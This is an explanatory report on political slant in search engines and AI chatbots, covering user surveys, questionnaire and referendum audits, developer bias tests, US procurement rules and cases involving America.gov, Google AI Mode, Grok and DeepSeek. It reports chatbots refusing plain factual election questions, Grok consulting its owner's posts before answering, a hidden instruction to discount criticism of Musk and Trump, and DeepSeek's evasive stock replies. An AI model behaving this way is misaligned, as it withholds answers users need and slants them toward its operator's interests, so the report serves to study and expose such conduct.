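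An audit of political slant could easily miss this problem. A Wikipedia snippet that names the wrong representative favours neither party, and a researcher who rates sources would probably count it as neutral, but it still leaves the voter worse off, whatever her politics. This does not contradict the audit by Wan and colleagues, who searched for members by name and so already had the information these voters lacked.

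*Googling for Abortion* applied a similar test to a deeply divisive subject. Its researchers ran ten queries from 467 American locations weekly for 14 weeks, imagining a woman looking for an abortion provider. They checked whether Google directed her to abortion clinics or to crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. A centre is a poor result for that search even if the woman is conservative on most other issues, so the test measures usefulness without anyone having to decide how many pages each side should get.

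Researchers have also begun to audit AI-written answers. Before the 2026 midterms, States United's *AI and Elections* examined how ChatGPT and Google's AI responded to common questions from voters. The answers were incomplete and inconsistent, although such systems were becoming more accurate.

To find out whether slant makes results less useful, researchers would need to score the same results pages for slant and usefulness. *Evaluation Metrics* did this for only two engines, which may differ in many other ways. A larger audit could run several hundred political questions with known answers on many engines and record each page's lean and whether it contained the answer. As in the proposed trial of slanted engines, the researchers should report separately on answers that suit the operator's side and those that do not.

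## Political slant that users perceive in chatbot answers

In an audit, researchers decide which way a page leans. They can also show people an answer and ask which way they think it leans. The slant that people report is called perceived slant. People may misjudge an answer, but their judgement affects what they do with it. A voter who wrongly thinks a chatbot favours the other party may dismiss a correct answer about a rent cap, while one who misses a real slant may trust a misleading answer. Researchers therefore study perceived slant separately.

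Estimates of how many people this affects vary. The political economist Andrew Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that about one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. In the Washington Post investigation *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which few Americans used AI directly to understand politics, but nearly half occasionally used it for news.

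### How Americans judged 24 models

Hall, Justin Grimmer and Sean Westwood ran the largest study of perceived slant in 2025. They put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, on topics including school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The researchers wanted questions that ordinary users might ask, because Hall thinks political quizzes don't reflect how people use chatbots.

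According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of chatbot answers in head-to-head comparisons that did not name the models. That is 18 per person, or about 22 for each pair of models on each topic if the researchers spread them evenly.

Comparing two answers is easier than scoring one, because people who disagree about whether an answer is "slightly" or "very" left-leaning can still agree on which of two answers leans further. But comparisons alone can't show where neutral is. If answer A is to the left of answer B, both may lean left, or A may be neutral and B lean right. Hall writes that respondents also said whether they found an answer slanted and in which direction, and that the researchers averaged these judgements. The study's neutral point is therefore whatever Americans in 2025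 regarded as unslanted.

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least, with OpenAI's perceived slant about four times as large as Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI advertises unbiased answers, but respondents rated its models the second most slanted. On average, the ratings for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

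One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. They rated an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

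The researchers repeated the study with the major models available in late summer 2025. This time respondents rated all of them except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and xAI's Grok had become the model they saw as most left-leaning. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models for which Hall reports results by party.

When prompted to be neutral, the models used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" in their answers. Respondents, especially Republicans, saw less slant in these answers and rated their quality higher. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

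It is less clear what the neutral prompt improved. If a chatbot added "this is a complex issue" to an answer with three arguments for a rent cap and one against, the answer might seem fairer even though the arguments were the same. Researchers could find out by varying the cautious phrases and the balance of arguments separately.

Users who shared an answer's political slant also seemed to want less of it. Democrats and Republicans each rated the quality of answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other party's supporters did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher ratings to answers that respondents had scored as unslanted. This supports the premise that users would not choose a worse answer in order to get a political slant.

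People may call an answer unslanted because they like it. The neutral prompt gives better evidence because the researchers decided which answers came from it. Even so, a high rating doesn't show that an answer was accurate or complete.

People's choices can also differ from their ratings. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose a left-leaning bot over a right-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This suggests that liberals were more inclined than conservatives to pick a bot from their own side. It doesn't contradict Hall's figures, because participants chose between two slanted bots, so we can't tell how many would have preferred a neutral one.

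### From perceived slant to actual slant

People with strong opinions often see neutral coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In a 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports favoured the other side. If chatbots were neutral and only this effect were at work, Republicans would see the chatbots as left-leaning and Democrats would see them as right-leaning.

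Instead, both parties mostly saw a lean to the left, though Republicans thought it was larger. Suppose Republicans place an answer five points left of neutral and Democrats place it one point left. Hostility could explain the four-point gap, but not why Democrats see any left-leaning slant at all. If hostility never makes Democrats see an answer as further left than they otherwise would, at least one point must have another cause. The Democrats' ratings are therefore a cautious estimate of the slant that both parties see.

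Both parties could still be wrong about the slant they perceive. Because the names were hidden, the companies' reputations can't explain it, but people on both sides may associate certain words or an academic tone with the left. They may also mistake an accurate statement for a political one. An honest summary of research on rent control might report that the policy tends to reduce the supply of rental housing. Readers could reasonably say that this helps the right-wing side of the debate, but leaving it out would make the answer worse.

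Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose questions about values that facts can't settle, so they doubt that their respondents were mistaking facts for slant. They caution that perceived slant is only one of several standards for judging a chatbot. Hall told Harrison that an answer users consider neutral may be factually wrong, and that neutrality can favour the status quo. The team planned to test questions with clear factual answers. Hall suspects people may perceive bias even in a chatbot that only states facts.

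Reading the answers for their arguments is a useful check. Schaul's newspaper put the same researchers' questions to six newer models in 2026, limiting each answer to 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results by model:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
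|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

OpenAI and Google are again at opposite ends, which suggests that respondents in 2025 were reacting to something in the text. Only one of GPT-5.5's answers had exclusively right-leaning arguments. Even Arya, which the social media company Gab says it built on conservative principles, argued for the left more often than for the right. DeepSeek fits less well, since respondents had rated its earlier models as close to neutral.

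Small differences in the table mean little. If each model answered 30 questions, Claude and Grok differed by one answer. The 30-word limit also leaves little room for a second argument. OpenAI told the newspaper that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space for context. The limit makes the test less representative of long conversations, but it may reflect what people see when they read only the first sentence of an answer.

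A balanced answer isn't always a good one. Gemini gave arguments on both sides when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and no other model offered an argument in favour. Gemini's answer counts as balanced under the reporter's categories, although many users of either party might think the other models answered better.

### Questionnaires, essays and forced votes

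Researchers more often give chatbots a political questionnaire. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) audited 26 models using the Political Compass, a quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale, and other tests. About 96% fell in the quiz's left-libertarian quarter. Closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, gave more culturally progressive answers than open ones. Sakhawat and colleagues argue that a single left–right score is not enough to describe a model.

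Questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to how a model handles a real decision. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two Swiss tests. In one, 66 models answered the questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates complete before elections. In the other, nine leading models received official information about 48 national referendums and had to vote yes or no on each.

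On the questionnaire, the models' answers generally agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. In the referendums, most models' answers agreed more with the centre and centre-right. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower in the referendums than on the questionnaire, and agreement with the centre-right Liberals was six points lower. Barmettler notes that part of these falls comes from replacing a four-point scale with a yes or no, but that this doesn't account for the shift away from the left.

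GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss public's vote in 98% of the referendums, which took place between 2021 and 2026. Some of these matches may reflect outcomes memorised from the training text rather than an evaluation of the arguments. Researchers could check this by testing models on referendums that have not yet been held.

Two models rejected most proposals, almost regardless of which side supported them. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals that progressives supported and 94% of those that conservatives supported. Someone who tested Grok only on progressive proposals would have concluded that it was strongly conservative.

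Refusals are another complication. Barmettler left Gemini out of the main referendum analysis because it refused to vote in 98% of cases. A refusal favours neither side but is useless to someone who wanted an answer. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) first model whether a chatbot answers and then estimate the slant of its answers. Their method also accounts for some questions being harder to agree with than others.

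Counting refusals as neutral can make a chatbot look less slanted than the answers it gives. For example, one chatbot might respond to all of 100 questions, with 60 left-leaning answers and 40 right-leaning ones. Another might refuse 80 of the questions and give 15 left-leaning answers and 5 right-leaning ones. If refusals count as neutral, the second chatbot looks half as slanted, because its left-leaning answers outnumber its right-leaning ones by 10 instead of 20. Yet 75% of its actual answers lean left, compared with 60% of the first chatbot's.

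Some researchers examine longer text. David Rozado combined political tests with analysis of what models write, and found that models leaned left across these methods. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that Paul Röttger and colleagues asked models to write about debated issues and found that the texts were close to the positions of US Democrats.

The results were different in Sweden before its 2026 election. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 issues, including arguments, analyses and social media posts. The researchers compared each text's position with those of the Swedish parties. Most models were near the middle and favoured no single party. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's deviated significantly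 on migration, crime and gender.

Forcing chatbots to choose produces the starkest results. In October 2026, Convovo, an American research and design studio, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT named the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok named the Republican in 92%. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

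These figures show how consistently each model picked a party, not how strongly it leaned. A model that always picked the better case would name one party 100% of the time even if it rated that party's case only slightly better in every race. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The two models also used different sources. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

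The same two families of models look very different from one test to the next:

| Test | OpenAI's models | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived slant, first round (Harrison) | Most left-leaning | Second most left-leaning |
| Swiss referendums (Barmettler) | Voted with the public in 98% of cases | Voted no in 94% of cases |
| Answers of 30 words (Schaul) | Mostly left-leaning arguments only | More often left only than right only |
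| Swedish writing tasks (Chalmers University of Technology) | Mostly neutral | Deviated on some issues |
| Forced vote (Bot Mutiny) | Democrats | Republicans |

Answer length may explain much of the difference for OpenAI's models. A model that leans slightly left can include both sides in an essay but has to leave something out of a 30-word answer. The Swedish test also compared the texts with Swedish parties, so its political middle may not match the American one.

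Grok's results are harder to explain. A model can give left-leaning arguments on many issues and still name Republican candidates, because choosing a candidate involves more than adding up policies. The versions also differed, and Grok may have changed over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed. Buyl and colleagues argue that a model's leanings reflect its maker's ideology, but that is a separate question.

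Few of these tests check whether the slanted answers were also less accurate. Forum AI came closer when it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or sourcing. That figure combines three faults, so it doesn't measure how common bias was. But nearly 36% of the answers contained at least one factual error.

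News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mainly favoured the right, while those of the other three chatbots favoured the left. Grok also made factual errors in nearly 52% of its answers about elections, the highest rate of the four. A conservative who chose Grok for its politics would have received more errors, though the comparison does not show that the slant caused them.

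### How developers test their own models

Anthropic tests whether its models help both political sides equally. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the test, which uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an essay defending Democratic health policy, and the other for an essay defending Republican health policy. A model scores low on even-handedness if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. The company separately measures refusals and how often answers acknowledge opposing views.

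Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for political even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Tokenfeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially, it promises* reports scores of 95% and 96% for two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic again reported on political even-handedness in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

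Grok scored 96% on the paired prompts, yet survey respondents judged it the most left-leaning model. Both results could be accurate, because the paired prompts mainly test essays written on request, while the survey tested answers to open questions. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against a rent cap and still support the cap whenever someone asked whether it was a good idea. The paired-prompt test also checks for evidence of similar strength on both sides, which may be the wrong goal if the evidence is unequal.

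OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving personal political opinions, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier OpenAI models. The remaining bias appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged questions, and strongly liberal wording affected them more than strongly conservative wording did.

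OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones, and if one in 1,000 were, it would be 10%. The test also leaves out web search, so it can't detect a slant in which sources ChatGPT finds.

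Both companies had AI models grade the answers. In Anthropic's test, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed 85% of the time. But graders can agree because they make the same mistake. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but 2.0% of far-right content.

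Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked. Such a rating would hide the loss to a user whose request the chatbot had avoided.

Hall objects that companies should not grade themselves and that AI grades often differ from the public's. He is right that a company's own test is weak evidence of its neutrality, especially if the company also decides what counts as objective. But Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat its test with other graders. Public ratings are also limited, because they measure what sounds fair to the public.

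### What the US government asks of vendors

Political slant in chatbots now also affects government contracts. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. A follow-up memo in December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Department of Energy (2026) explained these requirements in its own purchasing guidance in May.

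Under the memo, agencies must request an AI vendor's rules for acceptable use, its documents describing the model, its guidance for users and a way for users to send feedback. Reuters reported that the government would make vendors measure political bias, but these minimum requirements are weaker. An agency that wants more assurance may also request the results of the vendor's bias tests. The memo's example of such a test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which closely resembles Anthropic's method.

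The memo points towards testing for equal treatment rather than surveying how users perceive the answers. Users' perceptions come in mainly through complaints, because agencies must let their staff report outputs that violate the principles. Complaints are a poor way to find a slant that harms users who share it, because they may not notice that anything is missing.

The neutrality principle also depends on intention. It forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily see them. A prompt-pair test could detect unequal treatment but could not show whether the developer intended it. The exception for visible judgements is more sensible for users, since a slant does less harm when people know about it.

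Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor could choose a test on which its model does well. Grok 4, for example, did much better on Anthropic's paired prompts than in the survey from late summer 2025.

### What perceived slant costs

A chatbot can be less persuasive when users believe it is biased, even if its answers are accurate. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that each job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a US citizen.

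Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1 in three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

- The control group received no warning.
- A second group read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a political side.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party.
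- A fourth group read the same warning, along with facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party and a photograph of him with one of its politicians.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group but by only 0.86 in the group that saw the strongest warning. That warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter political warning reduced it by 23%, and the general warning had no significant effect. In the control group, 34.4% of participants completely gave up their belief, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

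The researchers gave the model the same instructions in every group, so the warnings caused the difference. Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and slightly less likely to trust chatbots in general. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

The researchers used only true facts to warn Democrats that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left. They could select facts to support either claim because Altman had donated to politicians on both sides. Someone who wants to discredit a chatbot could do the same. Being less persuaded after such a warning isn't necessarily irrational, since a source's bias is a good reason for caution. But in this experiment the caution left people further from the experts' view.

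The results come from one short conversation with one model, and participants knew they were in a study. The results also show a downside only for people who believe a chatbot opposes them. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not tell any participant that ChatGPT favoured that participant's party, so the experiment can't show whether a like-minded user would trust the chatbot more.

A further experiment could add that warning and have the chatbot argue for the correct view in some conversations and a mistaken one in others. Participants would be told the truth afterwards. If people believed a like-minded chatbot more readily, they would learn more from it when it was right and be misled more when it was wrong. Whether they gained or lost overall would then depend on how often the chatbot's slant led it to the wrong answer.

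## Whether results and answers follow the operator's views

Gab's chatbot Arya leaned left even though its owner leans right. Nearly all the models tested with political questionnaires also scored left of centre, although their owners disagree about politics. A slant is therefore weak evidence that a system favours its operator's views unless someone shows that the slant varies with those views.

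### Evidence that would tie a slant to the operator

A change in the results after the operator acts would help show whether they follow the operator's views. Suppose a property developer buys a search engine in March. In February, five of the top ten results for "effects of rent control" supported the policy, and by May only two do. If the number fell from five to four on rival engines over the same months, new articles or events probably explain one of the three lost results, and the sale is a likely cause of the other two.

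The slant should also follow the owner's views from topic to topic. Suppose the owner has public views on ten issues and the engine tilts her way on nine. If each tilt were equally likely to go either way, nine or more matches would happen about 1% of the time. But if she agrees with other conservatives on all ten issues, any right-leaning engine would match her views, whoever owned it. Issues on which she disagrees with them are better evidence. If she wants more immigration and the engine favours her view on that too, a general lean to the right can't explain it. Most owners probably have few such views, though, and if there were only two to check, both would match by chance a quarter of the time.

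The other explanations also have to fit worse, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Source material | Other systems that draw on the same pages lean the same way |
| Training methods | Models from companies with very different owners lean the same way |
| Caution | Silence on topics that embarrass either side |
| Outside pressure | Changes that follow a government's demands, even where the owner disagrees |
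| Error | Failures on questions of little political interest as well |
| Operator's views | Changes that follow the owner's opinions, including the unusual ones |

These causes can overlap. A company that fears the government might become cautious only about topics that annoy the government. Its results would then look much like those of a company that agreed with the government.

### Models from different countries and companies

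Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, compared 19 models from developers in eight countries. They used a two-step method to get closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire does.

The researchers asked a model to describe a political figure, with a prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Then they showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the figure, on a scale from very negative to very positive. They repeated this for 3,991 figures in up to six languages. To see which causes each model favoured, they averaged its ratings over groups of figures, such as those who support the European Union.

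Chinese models prompted in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models prompted in English did, and rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists less favourably. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures with progressive values, while xAI's Grok rated figures associated with national sovereignty more highly than Gemini did.

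The same model also gave different ratings when prompted in different languages. This part of the slant more likely comes from what people have written in each language than from the owner's opinions, which don't change when a user switches from English to Russian. Buyl and colleagues argue that the regional differences suggest companies' design choices also matter, such as which texts they train on and how they use human feedback.

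The study is good evidence that slant is associated with a model's origin, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the slant. A company in Beijing has Chinese training text, staff and customers and is subject to Chinese law, and any of these could produce the pattern. The researchers did not try to identify causes, because they knew too little about how the companies had built the models. They also had no separate measure of what the companies' owners or staff believed. Because each model rated its own descriptions, a difference between two models could partly reflect how they rate text rather than how they write it.

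Some of the results fit the makers' views poorly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini, although Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, has often accused rival companies' models of left-wing bias. The two Chinese models that the researchers compared most closely also differed. Baidu's was more favourable to central planning, and Alibaba's to environmental causes and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that this is because Baidu aims at the Chinese market and Alibaba at an international one, in which case the difference would reflect commercial aims rather than the companies' opinions.

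### Two chatbots that would not name the winner

In autumn 2026, both the US government's chatbot, America.gov, and Google's AI Mode failed to say who won the 2020 presidential election.

When President Trump launched America.gov, which the government operates, on 29 September, its chatbot contradicted his false claim that he won the 2020 election. Weissert and his colleagues also received answers stating that the Constitution bars a third term and that human emissions cause most recent warming. But while Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began to decline "political questions", including ones about the 2020 election, his impeachments and his felony charges.

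The timing and choice of topics suggest that the operator influenced the chatbot's answers. Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* that the chatbot confirmed on its first day that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, contradicting a conspiracy theory that Trump promoted for years. The next morning, it declined to answer, though a rule against political commentary would not obviously cover a question about someone's birthplace.

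Other facts fit a deliberate change less well. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that on 30 September the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever. The refusals were also inconsistent. At about 9:15 that morning, Lotz could not get the chatbot to name the 2020 winner, but a colleague in Arkansas could. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, the original answers were back. They seem to have lasted, because *Google AI Search Refuses To Say Who Won The 2020 Election* (Bode, 2026) showed the site naming Biden four weeks later.

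David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz some harmless explanations. The questions might be borderline cases of what the model treats as too political, so whether it refuses them could be random. The site runs on both Gemini and Grok, which may handle such questions differently, and it can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Chance alone would be a plausible explanation only if each refusal were fairly likely. If each question had a one-in-five chance of a refusal, three refusals in a row, like the ones Lotz received, would happen less than 1% of the time. Stored answers could make such runs more common, though.

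Nobody has publicly established who changed what. According to the headline on Weissert's report, the White House made the chatbot stop, but The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated". I infer from the timing that a deliberate change is probably the best explanation of the first refusals.

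A Trump supporter who asked about the 2020 election could find the answer elsewhere in seconds, so the refusal wasted little of his time. The greater loss may have been an answer he would have believed. Calvert argues that an ally's advice is most useful when the ally unexpectedly disagrees. A supporter who distrusts newspapers might have accepted that Biden won if he had read it on a website that Trump himself had just launched, so the refusal withheld an answer from one of the few sources that could have changed his mind. He could see that the chatbot had declined to answer, however, so he was less likely to be misled than by a page of agreeable results.

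The evidence about Google suggests something different. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reports that someone posted two screenshots of AI Mode on the social network Bluesky late on 27 October, a week before the midterm elections. They showed that AI Mode refused to say whether Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska, was up for re-election, or to name the 2020 winner. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026), published the next day, reports that AI Mode sent users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission, while the Gemini app named Biden and gave the vote totals.

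Many people suspected that Google wanted to please the president. Molloy lists some reasons: Google gave $1 million to his inauguration, YouTube paid $24.5 million to settle his lawsuit, and Google Maps now shows American users "Lake America" in place of Lake Ontario. These facts suggest that Google responds to outside pressure, but not that anyone there thinks Trump won in 2020. Even a refusal meant to please him would therefore not have reflected Google's own views.

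Google's explanation was more specific than the White House's. In a statement quoted by Bickerton, Google told users that its software checks answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older elections against historical records. It said neither check had covered the 2020 election or the 2022 Senate races. If so, questions unrelated to Trump's claims should also have failed. The Murkowski screenshot, which appeared before Google gave this explanation, is consistent with it, since she last ran in 2022.

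The explanation does not account for why answers differed by location. Molloy reports that journalists who connected through Canada, France, Russia or Taiwan got a direct answer, and that one in Britain got Biden's name until she routed her connection through the United States. Google may have applied the check only to American users, as part of a general caution about elections there. States United found some evidence of such caution earlier in the year. From about 2 February, Google often replaced its AI summaries with a list of links when researchers asked about elections, while spot checks on other subjects still produced summaries.

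AI Mode was naming Biden again by the evening of 28 October. Google fixed the fault, but it is unclear when the fault began or what caused it, and outsiders can't check the company's account. An error made worse by caution still fits the evidence better than a political decision. Google's internal records could settle the question if they showed when the checking software stopped working for 2020 and what else changed that day.

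Users who wanted the 2020 result lost little, because AI Mode pointed them to official sources. The refusal about Murkowski could have mattered more, because Alaskans planning their vote needed to know which seats were on the ballot, whether or not they were Republicans.

### Searches about Trump's and Biden's health

A difference in when Google shows AI summaries is harder to explain by a gap in election data. In autumn 2025, The Verge reported that Google showed an AI summary for searches about whether Biden had signs of dementia, but not for similar searches about Trump. Google replied that its AI features do not respond to every query.

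General caution about health claims should have affected both searches. Google might reasonably be more careful about a sitting president than a former one, or it might have feared Trump's reaction. Both motives would produce the same results. The difference could also be due to chance, since small changes in wording can make AI summaries appear or disappear. If each search had a 50% chance of producing a summary, only one search would produce one in half of such pairs. A fair test would therefore need many wordings and should include questions about other sitting leaders.

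Trump's supporters also had reason to want a good answer. A Republican who saw a worrying video of Trump and asked what doctors could tell from it got less help than one who asked the same question about Biden.

### Grok and Musk's posts

In July 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 4, users found that it sometimes searched for posts by its owner, Elon Musk, before giving its opinion on contested subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They could see these searches of X, Musk's social network, in the log of the model's work. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this behaviour and found nothing in the model's standing instructions that told it to do so.

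xAI later explained that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model looked up what the company or Musk had said so that it could match them. The company then changed the instructions to tell Grok not to rely on their stated beliefs. This is much more direct evidence than a correlation between a model's answers and its owner's politics, because the log shows one of the steps in between. It is not evidence that Musk or anyone else at xAI planned it, but answers based on his posts would favour his views either way.

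In an earlier incident, in February 2025, users discovered that xAI had given Grok a written instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. The public learned what had changed and roughly who had changed it, which is more than it learned about America.gov.

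Even so, Grok has not consistently followed Musk's views. In the survey from late summer 2025, after both incidents, Americans judged it the most left-leaning of the major models, so an owner can evidently fail to make a model lean the way he wants.

Someone who admires Musk could be misled by such answers without noticing. Suppose he is 60% sure that a policy is right and trusts Musk to be right 80% of the time. A supportive post from Musk raises his confidence to 86%, as an agreeable report did for the voter in the rent-cap example. He then asks Grok for a second opinion, and Grok finds the same post and repeats its view. If he counts this as independent support, he becomes 96% sure, although he has learned nothing new. A user who disliked Musk would give the post less weight, so counting it twice would do less harm.

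### DeepSeek and the Chinese government

The Chinese company DeepSeek operates its own chatbot under pressure from the government in Beijing. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company's staff may or may not agree with the resulting answers, but the effect on users is much the same as if the state ran the chatbot.

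DeepSeek also publishes the files that other companies need to run its R1 model. Researchers can therefore compare R1 on DeepSeek's own site with R1 run by another company, which is close to changing only the operator. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) did this with a copy hosted by Amazon in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*. They asked both versions, and six other models and chatbots, 100 questions on subjects sensitive to Beijing.

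The study had no agreed standard for a correct answer, so it measured how far each model's answers departed from the others'. One measure was the average difference in meaning between a model's answer and the others'. For the second measure, a separate AI model scored each answer for traits such as evasiveness and refusal. If DeepSeek's answer scored 6 out of 7 and the others' median was 2, its deviation on that question was 4. A model's overall score was its median deviation across all questions.

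R1 on DeepSeek's own site differed significantly from the other models on both measures, but the Amazon copy did not. On 100 sensitive questions about American politics, neither version stood out. The slant therefore appeared on topics where the Chinese government has strong views, and mostly where DeepSeek controlled the service.

Meta's chatbot also differed from the other models on questions about Meta, while the freely available Llama 4 model behind it did not. This may be corporate self-protection rather than politics, but it suggests that an operator can change a model's answers without publishing a different model. Most of the comparison models were Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum accept that a comparison with Asian models could give different results.

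Some of the censorship is in R1 itself. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored its answers much less often, either by refusing, mostly when the prompts concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre, or by giving a stock reply that praised China without answering the question. V3's rate was lower partly because the researchers had chosen only prompts that R1 censored.

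This seems to conflict with the result for the Amazon copy, but both can be true. A collection of prompts that R1 censors shows that the censorship exists, but not how common it is on ordinary questions about China. The median can also miss frequent evasion, because a model that evaded 40 questions out of 100 could still have a median deviation of zero, though the average difference in meaning should have picked up some of that. Most likely, the model itself censors a fairly narrow set of topics and DeepSeek's own service adds more.

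The stock replies are less useful as well as slanted. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) scored how well models' answers stayed on topic. R1 scored about 0.60, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.80 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and the paper links R1's low score to its prepared replies about Chinese history and politics. Such replies are unhelpful to anyone who needs a date or a name for a history essay, including loyal members of the Communist Party.

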